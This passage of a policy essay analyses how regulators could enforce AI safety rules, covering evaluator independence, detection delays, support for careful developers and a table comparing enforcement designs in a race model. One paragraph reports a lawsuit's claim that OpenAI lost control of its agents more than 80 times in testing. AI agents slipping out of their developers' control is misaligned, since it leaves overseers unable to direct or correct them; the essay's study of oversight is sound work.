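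Money can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent of the company they examine, but it pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Lehane has endorsed two California bills that could help, one to designate qualified assessment organisations and one to set independence rules for AI auditors. A levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't control, would do more to separate evaluators' pay from the companies they examine.

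Even good evaluators shorten only the part of the delay that comes before detection. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, the month it happened, but California didn't sue until November, so nearly all of that delay came after detection. Evaluators can't fine anyone, and their findings matter only if a regulator receives them in a form it can use as evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

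An enforcer could check whether the arrangement works by counting the serious incidents that evaluators report before anyone else does. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If evaluators keep learning about such incidents from lawsuits, they aren't shortening the delay.

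### Helping careful developers keep up

An enforcer can also reduce a violator's relative strength by making the constrained actors stronger. Grants, computing power or government contracts would offset the time that careful developers lose to safety work, and so lower g. In the race model, a fixed reward lost its effect more slowly than a fixed sanction. Support that permanently halved g would double both closing times, to 52 and 96 months.

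Whether anyone can afford this support depends on how much safety work slows a developer down. At the low estimate of g, 0.075 a year, the support would have to make careful developers about 8% larger each year than they would be without it. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, that is roughly $1.3 billion for the half-year, if revenue is a fair measure of strength. At the high estimate, 0.68, the support would have to nearly double their size every year, which no government is likely to pay for.

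Public programmes are far smaller. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, plus computing power from Amazon, for research on keeping AI systems under control. The fund supports researchers, and developers can use the results, but it doesn't compensate companies for following the rules.

Procurement could do more because governments buy AI anyway. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A government could attach safety conditions to its contracts in the same way. This would work only if the contracts were large enough to matter to a violator and agencies refused the violator's product even when it was better.

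Support can also strengthen a future violator. A developer might follow the rules only until it has received the money, and it would then have more chips than before. Paying in instalments, or lending computing power instead of giving it away, would let the enforcer cut off support if the developer broke the rules. If a developer cuts its own safety spending as public money arrives, the support is paying for growth instead.

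### Comparing the designs

The closing times in this table depend on the illustrative strength chosen for each design, so they show how the designs work rather than which is best. Without any of these designs, the limits come after 26 and 48 months.

| Design | Assumed effect | Months to recovery and deterrence limits | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty tied to size or gains | γ stays at 0.8 | 59 and never | large firms settle for a smaller share of turnover |
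| Withholding inputs | g halves, then recovers | 38 and 62 | smuggled chips lose their premium |
| Pooled enforcement | λ stays at 0.1 | 38 and 48 | members make separate deals |
| Triggers and licences | enforcers always act, instead of 31% of the time | 26 and 48, up from 19 and 28 | waivers go to the largest firms |
| Embedded evaluators | detection delay halves | unchanged, but the violator has grown less when caught | outsiders find incidents first |
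| Support for careful developers | g halves | 52 and 96 | recipients cut their own safety spending |

Designs that change different quantities can reinforce one another. If a penalty tied to size holds γ at 0.8 and pooling holds λ at 0.1, the compliance threshold stays at 1/6 and the window never closes, however strong the violator becomes. But the enforcers would still have to collect the fine, and a violator that can pay to escape it would bring γ down again. So a coalition should probably secure the power to suspend a developer's access to its markets before it negotiates the size of any fine.
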